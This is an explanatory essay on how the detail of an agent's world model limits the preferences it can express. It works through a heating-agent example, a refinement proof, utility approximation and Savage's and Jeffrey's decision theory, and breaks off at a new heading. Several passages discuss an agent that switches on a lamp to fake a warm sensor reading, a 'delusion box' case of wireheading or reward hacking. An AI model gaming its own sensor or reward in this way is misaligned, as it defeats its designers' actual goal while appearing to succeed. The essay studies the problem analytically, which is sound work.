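# How the detail of an agent's world model limits the preferences it can have

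## World models, preferences and the question of detail

A world model is an agent's internal description of the situations it may be in and the outcomes of its actions. This description limits what the agent can want, because an agent can prefer one outcome to another only if its model represents them differently. For example, a thermostat that registers only temperature cannot prefer dry air to damp air.

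A slightly more complex heating agent illustrates this limit. The room is either warm or cold, and a wall sensor reads either warm or cold. The sensor can be wrong, so there are four possible situations. A coarse model that tracks only the reading has two states, while a fine model that tracks both the room's temperature and the reading has four.

| Room | Sensor reads | State in the coarse model | State in the fine model | Value if the goal is a warm reading | Value if the goal is a warm room |
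|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | warm | reads warm | room warm, reads warm | 1 | 1 |
| warm | cold | reads cold | room warm, reads cold | 0 | 1 |
| cold | warm | reads warm | room cold, reads warm | 1 | 0 |
| cold | cold | reads cold | room cold, reads cold | 0 | 0 |

To want a warm room regardless of what the sensor reads, the agent must rank a warm room with a warm reading above a cold room with a warm reading. The coarse model puts both cases in the same state, "reads warm", so an agent using it can't rank one above the other. The fine model allows this preference because it represents the two cases as separate states.

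### The basic terms

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. *World Models* (2026), a survey, found that the term is used both for systems that learn how an environment responds to actions and for video generators that do not represent actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model strictly, as an approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to help with understanding, prediction or decisions. The broad definition is more useful for questions about preference, because the situations a model can describe determine which preferences the agent could have, while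 its predictions about actions determine how well the agent can pursue them.

A *state* is one situation as the model describes it. Everything the model does not distinguish falls into the same state. (In control theory and machine learning the word more often means the true condition of the environment, which the agent may be unable to see. Zhu keeps that apart from the agent's learned representation and warns that the two need not match one to one.)

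An agent's model can distinguish two states that the agent cannot tell apart by observation. The fine agent has the same sensor as the coarse one, and it cannot observe the room directly. When the sensor reads warm, the fine agent can only assign a probability to the room being warm. Its advantage is that its model includes the possibility that the reading is wrong.

Sorting situations into states also involves some idealisation. If a model lumps A with B and B with C, it must lump A with C, but human perception does not follow this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, yet the first and last cups taste quite different. To separate the first cup from the last, a model with states has to put at least one pair of neighbours in different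 states.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent has a *preference* for A over B when it considers A more desirable or more worth choosing. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected value. The entry explains what these numbers mean using a traveller who likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be assigned 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist whenever an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. Two of these are completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity, which implies that its rankings do not run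 in circles.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act's *expected utility* as the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to that outcome. Suppose the heating agent has two options. It can run the boiler, which warms the room nine times in ten, and the sensor reading will match the room. Or it can switch on a lamp beside the sensor, which always produces a warm reading but leaves the room cold. If the agent's utility is 1 for a warm reading and 0 for a cold one, the boiler has an expected utility of 0.9 and the lamp 1, so the agent picks the lamp. If its utility is 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one, the boiler has an expected utility of 0.9 and the lamp 0, so it runs the boiler, but it can have this second utility function only if it has the fine model.

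The lamp is a household version of Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", which Hibbard (2011) discusses in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The box lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent which values a reward signal among its observations will use the box once it is confident that the box exists, since the box guarantees the maximum reward and working without it yields less on average. Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from a model of the environment, which the agent infers from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but is confident are resting in the kitchen. He cares how the dogs are, and judges this by his mental model of them. To care about dogs in this way, an agent needs a model that includes them. Hibbard concedes that a designer has to specify in advance what the agent should value, and that if the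 specification matches nothing in the model the agent later learns, the agent either fails or keeps searching.

*Capability* is how well an agent achieves a stated set of goals in a stated set of environments. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, informally define intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Richens and colleagues turn a similar idea into a testable condition. Their agent has a failure rate, δ, and a maximum depth, n, which is the number of sub-goals it can complete in sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

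### What a model can express and what an agent wants

A preference is *expressible* in a model if it ranks two situations equally whenever the model puts them in the same state. The expressible preferences make up the model's range of possible goals, many of which no sensible designer would choose. For example, a preference for the sensor's reading to differ from the room's temperature is expressible in the fine heating model.

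A *held* preference is one that guides the agent's choices. An agent with the fine model may still hold only the coarse agent's goal. If its utility depends only on the reading, it will switch on the lamp even though its model represents the room as cold. The finer model allows the agent to prefer a warm room but doesn't cause it to. Bostrom (2012) similarly remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, the set may need to be integrated with the agent's decision processes.

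Revealed preference theory, popular among economists, treats a held preference as nothing more than a pattern of choice, while most philosophers regard it as a judgement that explains choices. The dispute matters here because agents with different models can make the same choices. Without the lamp, the coarse agent and the warm-room agent both run the boiler whenever the reading is cold. An observer could watch them for a year and attribute to the coarse agent a preference that its model cannot express.

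An agent may also hold a preference that it cannot act on. If somebody disconnects the boiler, the agent can still want a warm room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lottery, where people have preferences about the outcome even though nobody can choose it. Sometimes the agent has the means to act but lacks the information. If the sensor is stuck at warm, the agent can run the boiler all day to be safe, but it cannot adjust the heating to the room's condition. An agent's failure to pursue a goal is therefore poor evidence that its model leaves the goal out.

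### What counts as more detail

Adding different kinds of detail to the heating agent's model would make different preferences possible. Finer distinctions between temperatures would let it prefer 21 degrees to 20. A longer memory would let it want a steady temperature, which a model of only the present moment can't represent. With more objects and relations in the model, the agent could want the bedroom to be cooler than the study.

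A world model that represents causes and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise) allows further preferences. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses a photograph of an action above water as an example. A viewer recognises at once that the same action would end in catastrophe if the water were not there. A heating agent that could represent counterfactuals could want to warm rooms that would otherwise have stayed cold. Without them, it could not tell whether it had warmed a room or the afternoon sun had.

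A world model can also represent what other agents know. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) lists this among the things that a world model should support. With such knowledge, the heating agent could want the tenant to believe that the room is warm. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, adds that the model must include the agent itself.

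Models cannot always be ranked by detail, because they may track different facts. A model that tracks the current reading and the reading an hour ago has four states, as many as the model that tracks the room and the current reading. Only the first can express a preference for an unchanged reading, and only the second can express a preference for a warm room. Counting states would rate them equal, even though each contains a distinction that the other lacks. An eight-state model that tracks all three facts is more detailed than either, because it keeps every distinction in both.

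No usable world model keeps every detail. The Shanghai team defines a world model as a compression of the world's state transitions under finite computing resources, and wants it to discard nuisance variation in video, such as illumination, texture and viewpoint. This is sensible for a robot that has to pick up cups, but a different goal can make any discarded detail relevant. An agent whose model leaves out illumination cannot have a preference about how the cups are lit.

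### Accuracy, refinement and replacement

A world model can make accurate predictions without being detailed. Zhu gives an extreme case in which the encoder, the part of a system that turns observations into an internal representation, maps every history to the same constant. The system then predicts its own next representation perfectly, but that representation contains no useful information. Similarly, the coarse heating model might forecast every future reading correctly without representing the room.

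A detailed model can still be inaccurate. If the fine model includes the false belief that the sensor never fails, it can still express the warm-room preference, and the agent may hold that preference. But in a cold room with a faulty sensor, the agent will do nothing because it believes it has achieved its goal. Hibbard later wrote in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that errors in the environment model cause errors in a utility function computed from it. This kind of inaccuracy makes the agent worse at pursuing its goal but does not limit which goals it can have.

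When an agent's model changes, the kind of change affects what happens to its old goals. A *refinement* splits old states into finer ones and keeps every old distinction. The move from the coarse heating model to the fine one is a refinement, because each of the four new states lies wholly inside one of the two old ones. An agent that wanted a warm reading can still want exactly that. A *replacement* leaves some old distinctions without an exact counterpart in the new model.

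de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied replacement. (An ontology is the stock of things and properties that a model treats as existing.) His first example is also a heating agent, one that keeps a region of space at a set temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If its designers swap its classical physics for quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it is no longer obvious how the agent should value any given state.

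In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four cells and wants to be at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, and values each new state by applying the old utility function U to the corresponding old state. If the new model is a refinement of the old one, φ is easy to find because it sends each fine state to the coarse state that contains it. In the corridor, the two ends match exactly, but the new middle cell has no exact match because it is two steps from each end, while every inner cell in the old model was one step from an end. One could stipulate that the old second cell has split in two, but splitting the third would fit just as well.

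De Blanc used a computer to search for the map under which each model best simulates the other. The best result of ten runs assigned the middle cell to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The agent's goal was preserved because it concerned an end of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the same map would have given the middle cell about half the value of full success, a compromise that nothing in the original goal justifies. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is not computationally tractable for large models.

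### Two claims and the evidence for them

The first claim is that refining a world model enlarges the range of goals an agent can have. The table above shows this for the heating agent, and a short proof extends it to refinements in general. Related work includes decision theory on coarse and fine descriptions, and theorems about which tasks a reward function can capture when it depends only on the agent's current state. The claim is only about which preferences can be expressed, and it does not apply to replacing the model, which can remove goals as well as add them.

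The second claim, that more detail also tends to make an agent more capable, holds less strictly. Extra detail takes memory, computation and data, and an agent may use all three on distinctions that never affect its success. The choice of goal can also bias a comparison of capability. If both heating agents are scored on keeping the room warm, with the lamp in reach, the agent with the finer model wins almost by definition, because the coarse model cannot express that goal. For a fair test, the goals should be fixed beforehand and include some that both models can express.

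Theorems supply part of the evidence. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent competent at a wide enough set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that, like the heating agent, cannot see everything that matters. Both results need careful reading. Richens and colleagues take the set of states as given and measure errors in the transition probabilities, which is accuracy in the sense above, so a further step is needed to connect their theorem to detail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses rational choice theory to examine what agents gain by refining their values as well as their beliefs.

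Philosophical arguments about whether intelligence and goals can vary independently bear on both claims. Bostrom thinks that they largely can, but allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations. The proofs leave open whether an agent whose model includes a distinction comes to care about it, and whether the agent can then act accordingly. Experiments on trained networks and on animals address these two questions.

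## The formal argument that a finer model can express more preferences

The difference between the two heating agents is an instance of a general result with a short proof. Let m be the function that assigns each situation to a state of the agent's model, and let u be a utility function that assigns each situation a number. The agent can use u only if the state is enough to fix the number. So u is expressible in m if there is a function v from states to numbers such that, for every situation a,

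u(a) = v(m(a)).

The shorthand for this is u = v∘m, meaning "apply m, then v".

In the coarse heating model, m(a) is the sensor's reading. The goal of a warm reading has the required form, with v equal to 1 for "reads warm" and 0 for "reads cold". The goal of a warm room can't be written in that form, because v would have to give "reads warm" two different values.

This condition is equivalent to the earlier definition of an expressible preference. If u = v∘m, two situations in the same state give v the same input, so they get the same utility. Conversely, if u is constant within each state, we can define v of a state as the utility of any situation in it.

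*Quantified preference logic* (2012) studies a similar condition. It considers worlds that can't be distinguished in an agent's vocabulary because swapping some of the objects turns one world into the other. A model is "utility-invariant" if it always gives such worlds equal utility. In such a model, an agent whose only predicate is "warm" can want exactly one of two rooms to be warm, but it can't want that room to be the bedroom. The restriction also affects reasoning, since some formulas about preference hold in every utility-invariant model but not in every model.

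### The proof

If a model f refines m, each state of f lies inside one state of m. So there is a function g that maps each state of f to the state of m that contains it, and m = g∘f. In the heating example, f gives the room's temperature and the sensor's reading, and g drops the room's temperature.

Take any utility function u that is expressible in m, so that u = v∘m for some v. Substituting g∘f for m gives

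u = v∘(g∘f) = (v∘g)∘f.

The function v∘g assigns numbers to fine states, so u is expressible in f too. The agent gives each fine state the value of the coarse state that contains it. An agent that wants a warm reading keeps its goal by assigning 1 to both fine states with a warm reading. De Blanc uses the same composition, with his map φ in place of g.

The converse fails if f splits even one state of m. In that case, some situations a and b have m(a) = m(b) but f(a) ≠ f(b). Let u be 1 for every situation in the same fine state as a, and 0 for all others. This u is expressible in f because it depends only on the fine state. It is not expressible in m, because a and b share a coarse state but u(a) = 1 and u(b) = 0.

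Refinement is also the only kind of change that is sure to keep every old goal. Suppose that a new model merges two situations, a and b, that m kept apart. Then m can express the goal of being in the state it assigned to a, but the new model can't. So one model can express every goal that another can exactly when the first refines the second. If neither model refines the other, each can express goals that the other can't.

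The proof works for any kind of situation, whether a moment or a whole history, so the result covers goals such as a steady temperature, although rewards that depend only on the current state raise further difficulties. Probability theory has a version of this result for continuous quantities, such as exact temperatures, under mild technical conditions.

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a parallel result about behaviour. They call one grouping of states "finer" or "more expressive" than another if any two states that it groups together are also together in the other. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an agent that groups two states together must use the same probabilities in both. Vereecken and colleagues show that one grouping is finer than another exactly when it allows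 every policy that the other allows.

When an agent cannot observe its state, a finer model can give it more preferences without giving it more policies. Both heating agents must choose their actions based only on the sensor reading, and the fine model gives its agent no additional policies of this kind. It does give the agent additional preferences, which affect which of the available policies it picks, so one agent runs the boiler and the other switches on the lamp even though they have the same sensor and controls.

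### How many more preferences

An agent can rank the two states of the coarse heating model in 2 ways without ties, and the four states of the fine model in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Allowing ties raises the totals to 3 and 75. The 75 consist of one ranking in which all four states tie, 14 with two levels of preference, 36 with three, and the 24 without ties.

The coarse model can express only 3 of the 75 preference orderings: indifference between all the states, a preference for warm readings and a preference for cold ones. It can't express any of the 24 strict rankings of the fine states, because it forces a tie between any two fine states that share a reading. The table also includes the eight-state model that tracks the room, the current reading and the reading an hour ago.

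| | Coarse model (2 states) | Fine model (4 states) | Eight-state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rankings | 2 | 24 | 40,320 |
| Rankings with ties allowed | 3 | 75 | 545,835 |
| Free parameters in a non-constant utility function | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The last row accounts for how strong the preferences are. A utility function over n states assigns a number to each state, but adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the agent's choices. We can therefore set the worst state to 0 and the best to 1, which leaves n − 2 numbers free. The traveller choosing between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff had three outcomes and so one free number, Bangkok's utility of 3/4.

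The coarse agent has only two states, so it can prefer a warm reading, prefer a cold one or be indifferent, and whichever attitude it has determines its choice between any two lotteries. With a third state, an agent can have infinitely many possible attitudes to lotteries, because the middle state's utility can take any value between 0 for the worst state and 1 for the best.

These counts assume that the agent can compare every pair of states. *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation* (Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes indifference, where the agent takes two alternatives to be equally good, from incomparability, where it expresses no preference between them. Allowing incomparability as well as ties gives 4 possible orderings of two states and 355 of four states.

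A larger count does not mean that the additional goals are worth having. If a model tracked the reading and whether the sensor had an odd or even number of dust specks, it would also have four states and 75 rankings, most of which would involve a preference about dust.

### The best approximation in a coarse model

An agent with the coarse model can't have the goal of a warm room, but it can have an approximation to it. For each coarse state, it has to choose a single number c to stand for the utilities of all the situations in that state. Suppose that situation i has utility uᵢ and makes up a share wᵢ of the cases in the state. Let ū be the weighted average of the utilities, Σ wᵢuᵢ. The expected squared error is then

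Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − c)² = Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − ū)² + (ū − c)².

The expansion has no cross term because the weighted deviations from an average sum to zero. Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c = ū. So the best approximation is the average utility within the state, and the remaining error is the variance of utility within the state.

Suppose the room is warm 90% of the time when the sensor reads warm. With a utility of 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one, "reads warm" has an average utility of 0.9. The mean squared error is then 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Setting c = 1, which treats every warm reading as a warm room, would raise the error to 0.10.

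Averages of this kind are common in research on state abstraction, which merges the states of a decision problem to make it easier to solve. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, define the reward in a merged state as a weighted average of the rewards in its members, and allow any weights that sum to 1. (Richard Jeffrey's decision theory values coarsely described prospects by a similar average, weighted by probability.)

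The average can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the agent again has the boiler and the lamp, but the radiator is now close to the sensor. The boiler always produces a warm reading, but in one run out of ten the rest of the room stays cold. The lamp works as before. The boiler costs 0.10 to run and the lamp 0.01. The 90% figure comes from a period when the agent had only the boiler.

| Option | Score in the coarse model | Score in the fine model |
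|---|---|---|
| Run the boiler | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Switch on the lamp | 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89 | 0 − 0.01 = −0.01 |

The coarse agent switches on the lamp, which loses 0.81 as measured by the goal it was supposed to approximate. The average was correct for the cases it came from, but the lamp changes the mix of cases, because every warm reading it produces occurs in a cold room.

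More data won't fix this. If the agent keeps using the lamp and updates its average, the value of "reads warm" falls towards zero for both options. Because both lead to the same coarse state and the lamp is cheaper, the lamp scores 0.09 more than the boiler whatever that value is.

Vereecken and colleagues give a small example with the same structure. They merge two of the five states in a decision problem. A particular action in the merged state then earns a reward of 0 if the agent arrived by one route and 1 if it arrived by another, so no single reward value is correct for both routes. They conclude that such a merger allows many abstract versions of the problem, depending on how the original states are weighted, and does not by itself determine which to use.

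A coarse agent could choose the boiler if its utility also depended on its action. Abel and colleagues define their averaged reward for each pair of state and action, so an agent could learn that the boiler averages 0.80 and the lamp −0.01. It would then make the right choice here, but its preference would be for running the boiler. If somebody opened all the windows, the reading beside the radiator would stay warm and the agent would count this as a success.

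Merging states does little harm when they are nearly alike in the ways that matter for the task. Abel and colleagues prove several bounds on the loss. One uses the value of each action, which is the total reward expected from taking it and then acting as well as possible, with future rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If each action's value differs by at most ε between merged states, acting on the merged model reduces the expected total reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

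With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 10. If merged states differ by 0.01, the loss is at most 2, but if they differ by 0.05, the bound rises to 10 and no longer rules out any loss. The bound is also uninformative in the heating example, where the coarse model merges a warm room with a cold one and their utilities differ by 1.

The choice of actions matters too. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) describes combinations of merged states and multi-step actions guaranteed to keep near-optimal policies available. But all of these guarantees are relative to a task. For example, merging states that share a thermometer reading but differ in room temperature is harmless for an agent seeking warm readings, but it leaves an agent seeking warm rooms unable to distinguish states it values differently.

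### What an agent can store and compute

The proof allows v to be any function from states to numbers, but an agent with finite memory can't store every such function. A model that tracks k yes-or-no features has up to 2ᵏ states, and a table of utilities needs one number for each state. With 20 features, that is up to 1,048,576 numbers, which a phone can store. With 300 features, it is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

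Many goals can be stated without a table. Coste-Marquis and colleagues distinguish a language's expressiveness, which is the set of orderings it can encode, from its succinctness, which is how little space the encoding takes. In one of the languages they study, the agent lists its goals as logical formulas with weights, and each alternative's penalty is the total weight of the goals it fails to satisfy. The goal of a warm room takes one short formula, whether the model has two features or 300.

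An additive utility function also saves space. It gives each feature its own score and sums the scores, so it needs only about k numbers, or about 20 in place of the million. It makes goals easier to specify, too. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) notes that people struggle to consider more than five or six attributes at once, and that an additive function lets them judge attributes separately. The paper calls additive utility the model of choice in most practical applications.

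An additive function, however, cannot represent a preference in which the value of one feature depends on another. Lang's *Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote* gives the example of a diner whose choice of wine depends on the main dish. In the fine heating model, an additive function can't represent a preference for the reading to match the room. It would have to give the two matching states the same total utility as the two mismatched ones, because each pair contains one warm room, one cold room, one warm reading and one cold reading. Additive functions can produce only 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the four states, and 17 of the 75 rankings that exist when ties are allowed.

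*Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) makes the same point with lotteries over health and wealth. In a version for the heating agent, one lottery gives an even chance of "warm room, warm reading" and "cold room, cold reading", and the other gives an even chance of "warm room, cold reading" and "cold room, warm reading". Each feature has the same odds in both lotteries, so any additive agent is indifferent between them, while an agent that wanted an accurate sensor would prefer the first.

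Some forms of utility function fall between a full table and an additive function. *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (2013) compares several forms and finds that stronger assumptions of independence between attributes allow more compact ones. One intermediate form still needs an exponential number of constants, while another, based on a stronger assumption, needs one simple function and one constant for each attribute.

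If an agent can store only additive functions, refining its model can remove a goal. For example, an agent whose model has one feature, whether the reading matches the room, can prefer a match. If the model is refined to track the room and the reading as separate features, the theorem guarantees that the preference is still expressible, but the agent can no longer store it as a sum of scores for the two features. To keep the goal, the agent has to store its old utility function v along with the function g, which works out from the new features whether there is a match. This takes roughly the space for v plus the space for g, so an agent that already stores v can keep the goal if it also has room for g.

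An agent may be unable to use a preference it has stored. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, study lists of rules such as "if I leave now, I prefer to fly" and "other things being equal, I prefer city 3 to city 1". Together these imply that a traveller leaving now would rather fly to city 3 than drive to city 1. The general language can represent any ordering, if necessary by listing all its comparisons, but many questions about an ordering written in it are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, so an agent could have a complete set of rules and still be unable to work out in time which of two options it prefers.

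A more detailed model also takes more data to learn. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) describe a trade-off in which finer abstractions have lower approximation error and coarser ones have lower estimation error. An agent that learns the value of each state by trial can estimate the average values of two coarse states well from 1,000 trials. In a model with 20 binary features, the same trials would reach fewer than one in a thousand of the 1,048,576 states, so the agent would have to guess the values of the rest by generalising from similar states.

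If a model distinguishes infinitely many situations, most of the preferences it can express have no finite description. We can show this by numbering the situations 1, 2, 3 and so on, and considering only goals that assign each situation a utility of 0 or 1. Given any list of such goals, we can construct another that disagrees with the first goal about situation 1, with the second about situation 2, and so on. The new goal differs from every goal on the list, so no list can contain every such goal. Finite descriptions, however, can all be listed, starting with the shortest. There are therefore uncountably many preferences but only countably many descriptions, so an agent with finite memory could hold only a vanishing fraction of the preferences the model can express.

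These limits shrink the range of goals a real agent could have, but a finer model can still add to that range. The proof's additional goal, being in one particular fine state, is among those that need the least memory. In a model with 20 yes-or-no features, naming the state takes 20 bits. The warm-room goal needs even less memory because it depends on a single feature.

### Possible goals and held goals

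The theorem is about which goals an agent can have. It assumes only a set of situations and two ways of sorting them into states. It assumes nothing about how the agent was designed, trained or evolved, so it can't determine which goals the agent comes to hold.

The probability that an agent with the fine model has a new goal depends on how the goal is chosen, so the counts alone don't determine it. Of the 75 rankings in the fine heating model, 72 are not expressible in the coarse one. If the agent's ranking were chosen uniformly at random, the probability of a new goal would be 96%. If a designer makes utility depend only on the sensor's reading, the probability is zero, however fine the model becomes. The theorem gives no reason to favour either way of choosing a goal.

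Refining the model doesn't make an agent adopt a new goal either, since the function v∘g reproduces its old preferences exactly. The agent will start caring about the room only if something else, such as a training signal, an inherited drive or an edit by its designer, attaches value to the new distinction.

The limits of an agent's model restrict what training can achieve. Suppose a designer visits the room every day and rewards the coarse heating agent only when the room is warm. If the agent can attach value only to states in its model, it will learn an average value for "reads warm" and still prefer the lamp.

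## Coarse and fine descriptions in decision theory

Decision theorists usually set out a problem as a table showing the outcome of each option in each state of the world. They must also choose how finely to describe the states and outcomes. Savage (1972) discusses the effects of this choice at length in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, which gave expected utility theory much of its modern form.

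### Small worlds and the grand world

Suppose a cook wants to know whether the one brown egg in a dozen is rotten. The relevant world has two states. If the cook wants to know which of the twelve eggs are rotten, the relevant world has 2¹², or 4,096, states. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the smaller world and a set of 2,048 states of the larger one. Savage describes the smaller world as the larger one with some distinctions neglected, so the larger world is a refinement of the smaller.

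In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. Two states seem to be enough to describe the problem, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would ruin the omelette, Savage adds that question to the description and gets four states.

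Anyone who kept adding questions would end up with the "grand world", in which a person makes a single decision about how to live, considering everything that could matter. Savage calls actually doing this "utterly ridiculous" and remarks that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People confine themselves to small worlds, but Savage could not formulate general rules for choosing one.

An outcome in a small world is usually a gamble in the grand world. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. A small world can treat these as three certain outcomes, but their value to Jones depends on events it leaves out. The convertible is worth more if he gets his holiday somewhere warm, and the cash is worth more if somebody in his family falls ill.

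Savage then worked out when the utilities and probabilities behind small-world choices agree with those of the grand world. The utilities always agree, to his surprise, because the small-world utility of an outcome is simply its expected utility in the grand world. The probabilities may not. Suppose an agent bets on an event B and receives a prize h if B happens and a lesser prize g otherwise. The probability of B that we would infer from its bets is

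Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the agent's grand-world probability, E(h − g) is how much more h is worth than g on average, and E(h − g | B) is the same average for the cases in which B happens. Q(B) equals P(B) only if these two averages are equal.

Suppose a woman thinks she has a 20% chance of falling ill. To her, $1,000 is worth 3 units if she is ill and 1 if she is well, so its expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. A bet that pays $1,000 if she falls ill is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A ticket with a 40% chance of $1,000 in an unrelated lottery is worth 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56, so she prefers the bet. She would be indifferent if the ticket's chance of winning were 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. An observer who treats $1,000 as the same outcome whether she is ill or well will therefore infer that she puts her chance of illness at about 43%. Her choices between such bets are consistent,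 so observing more of them would not reveal the mistake.

In this case, the coarse description makes a preference for having money when ill look like a belief. To identify an agent's preferences, observers therefore need to know how the agent describes its outcomes. Savage thought people would rarely be misled in this way. The numbers drawn in a lottery, for instance, don't normally affect what a car is worth to anyone. But he found no practical test for the misleading cases and called this "ground for caution".

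Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, uses health insurance to show why the problem is hard to avoid. A table of incomes with and without insurance makes the purchase look purely financial, but money may be worth more or less to someone who is sick. Savage's theory doesn't allow the table to list "reduced income in poor health" as an outcome, because it requires outcomes to be logically independent of states. The buyer would instead have to describe the outcome by whatever makes money matter more in illness, such as how much help to expect from family, charities and the state.

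Savage also requires the probabilities of the states to be independent of the option chosen, but people with insurance may take less care of themselves, which would change those probabilities. Bradley points out that these requirements favour different levels of detail. A coarse description of outcomes makes it easier to say what an option will lead to, while a fine one makes it easier to say what the result is worth.

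In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that people construct small worlds and judge probabilities and utilities within them. He rejects the picture implied by Savage's writing, in which the grand world provides the correct answer and small worlds approximate it. For Shafer, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the person's problem to that of a gambler in a game of pure chance, and the analogy may or may not be convincing. If he is right, a person may have no grand-world preference for the small-world one to match. Describing the options in more detail would then be part of how the insurance buyer forms a preference.

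### Jeffrey's averaging rule

Savage's decision theory separates states, outcomes and acts, but Richard Jeffrey's treats them all as propositions and gives each proposition both a probability and a desirability. Bradley explains that whether something is a state or an outcome depends on the person making the decision. For example, rain is a state of the world for a farmer but an outcome for a shaman who performs rain dances.

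The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Skyrms (1990) gives the rule as

V(P) = Σ Pr(Qᵢ | P) × V(Qᵢ & P),

where the Qᵢ are any set of possibilities of which exactly one must hold. Bradley's example of a traveller with an appointment shows how it works. Walking makes the traveller a little late and has a value of −1. The bus has a value of 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic, and the two are equally likely, so taking the bus is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. The traveller should take the bus.

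We can split heavy traffic into two cases. In a quarter of these journeys the traveller misses the appointment because of the delay, which has a value of −5, and in the rest the delay has a value of −1. The average value of heavy traffic is still 0.25 × (−5) + 0.75 × (−1) = −2. Calculated from all three cases, the value of the bus is 0.5 × 1 + 0.125 × (−5) + 0.375 × (−1) = −0.5, so it is the same however finely we describe the journey.

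This is why Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, credits Jeffrey with "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds". The agent doesn't have to reach the grand world before its calculation makes sense. According to the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James*, Joyce's own theory also makes expected utility independent of how one divides up the states, and requires an agent's preferences to have a coherent extension, meaning that preferences about finer possibilities can be added without contradiction. The coarse heating agent meets this requirement because its preference for a warm reading can be extended to the four fine states in many ways. The coarse preference doesn't determine which extension to use.

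Joyce has raised the small-world problem against other theories. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) takes up his complaint that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory doesn't apply to the small-world decisions people face, and proposes a variant that does.

Jeffrey's rule also avoids the mistake that led the coarse heating agent to the lamp, because it weights each outcome by its probability given the option. Given that the agent uses the lamp, the probability of a warm room is zero. But to apply the rule this way, the agent needs the finer model, which has propositions about the room. The rule ensures that coarse and fine values agree when the agent has both, but it can't supply a value for a distinction the agent has never drawn. If the traveller had never thought about losing the appointment, the −2 for heavy traffic would be a guess.

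In Ethan Bolker's version of the theory, every possible proposition can be split further, so there is no finest level of description. But an agent with finite memory has to stop somewhere. Bradley advises including a feature if the choice depends on it and the agent can judge it. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should consider the chance of rain and can ignore dust storms on Mars. But distinguishing wet from dry weather is of little use to someone who has no idea how likely rain is. So more detail improves decisions only up to a point, which depends on both what the agent wants and what it knows.

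### Becoming aware of new distinctions

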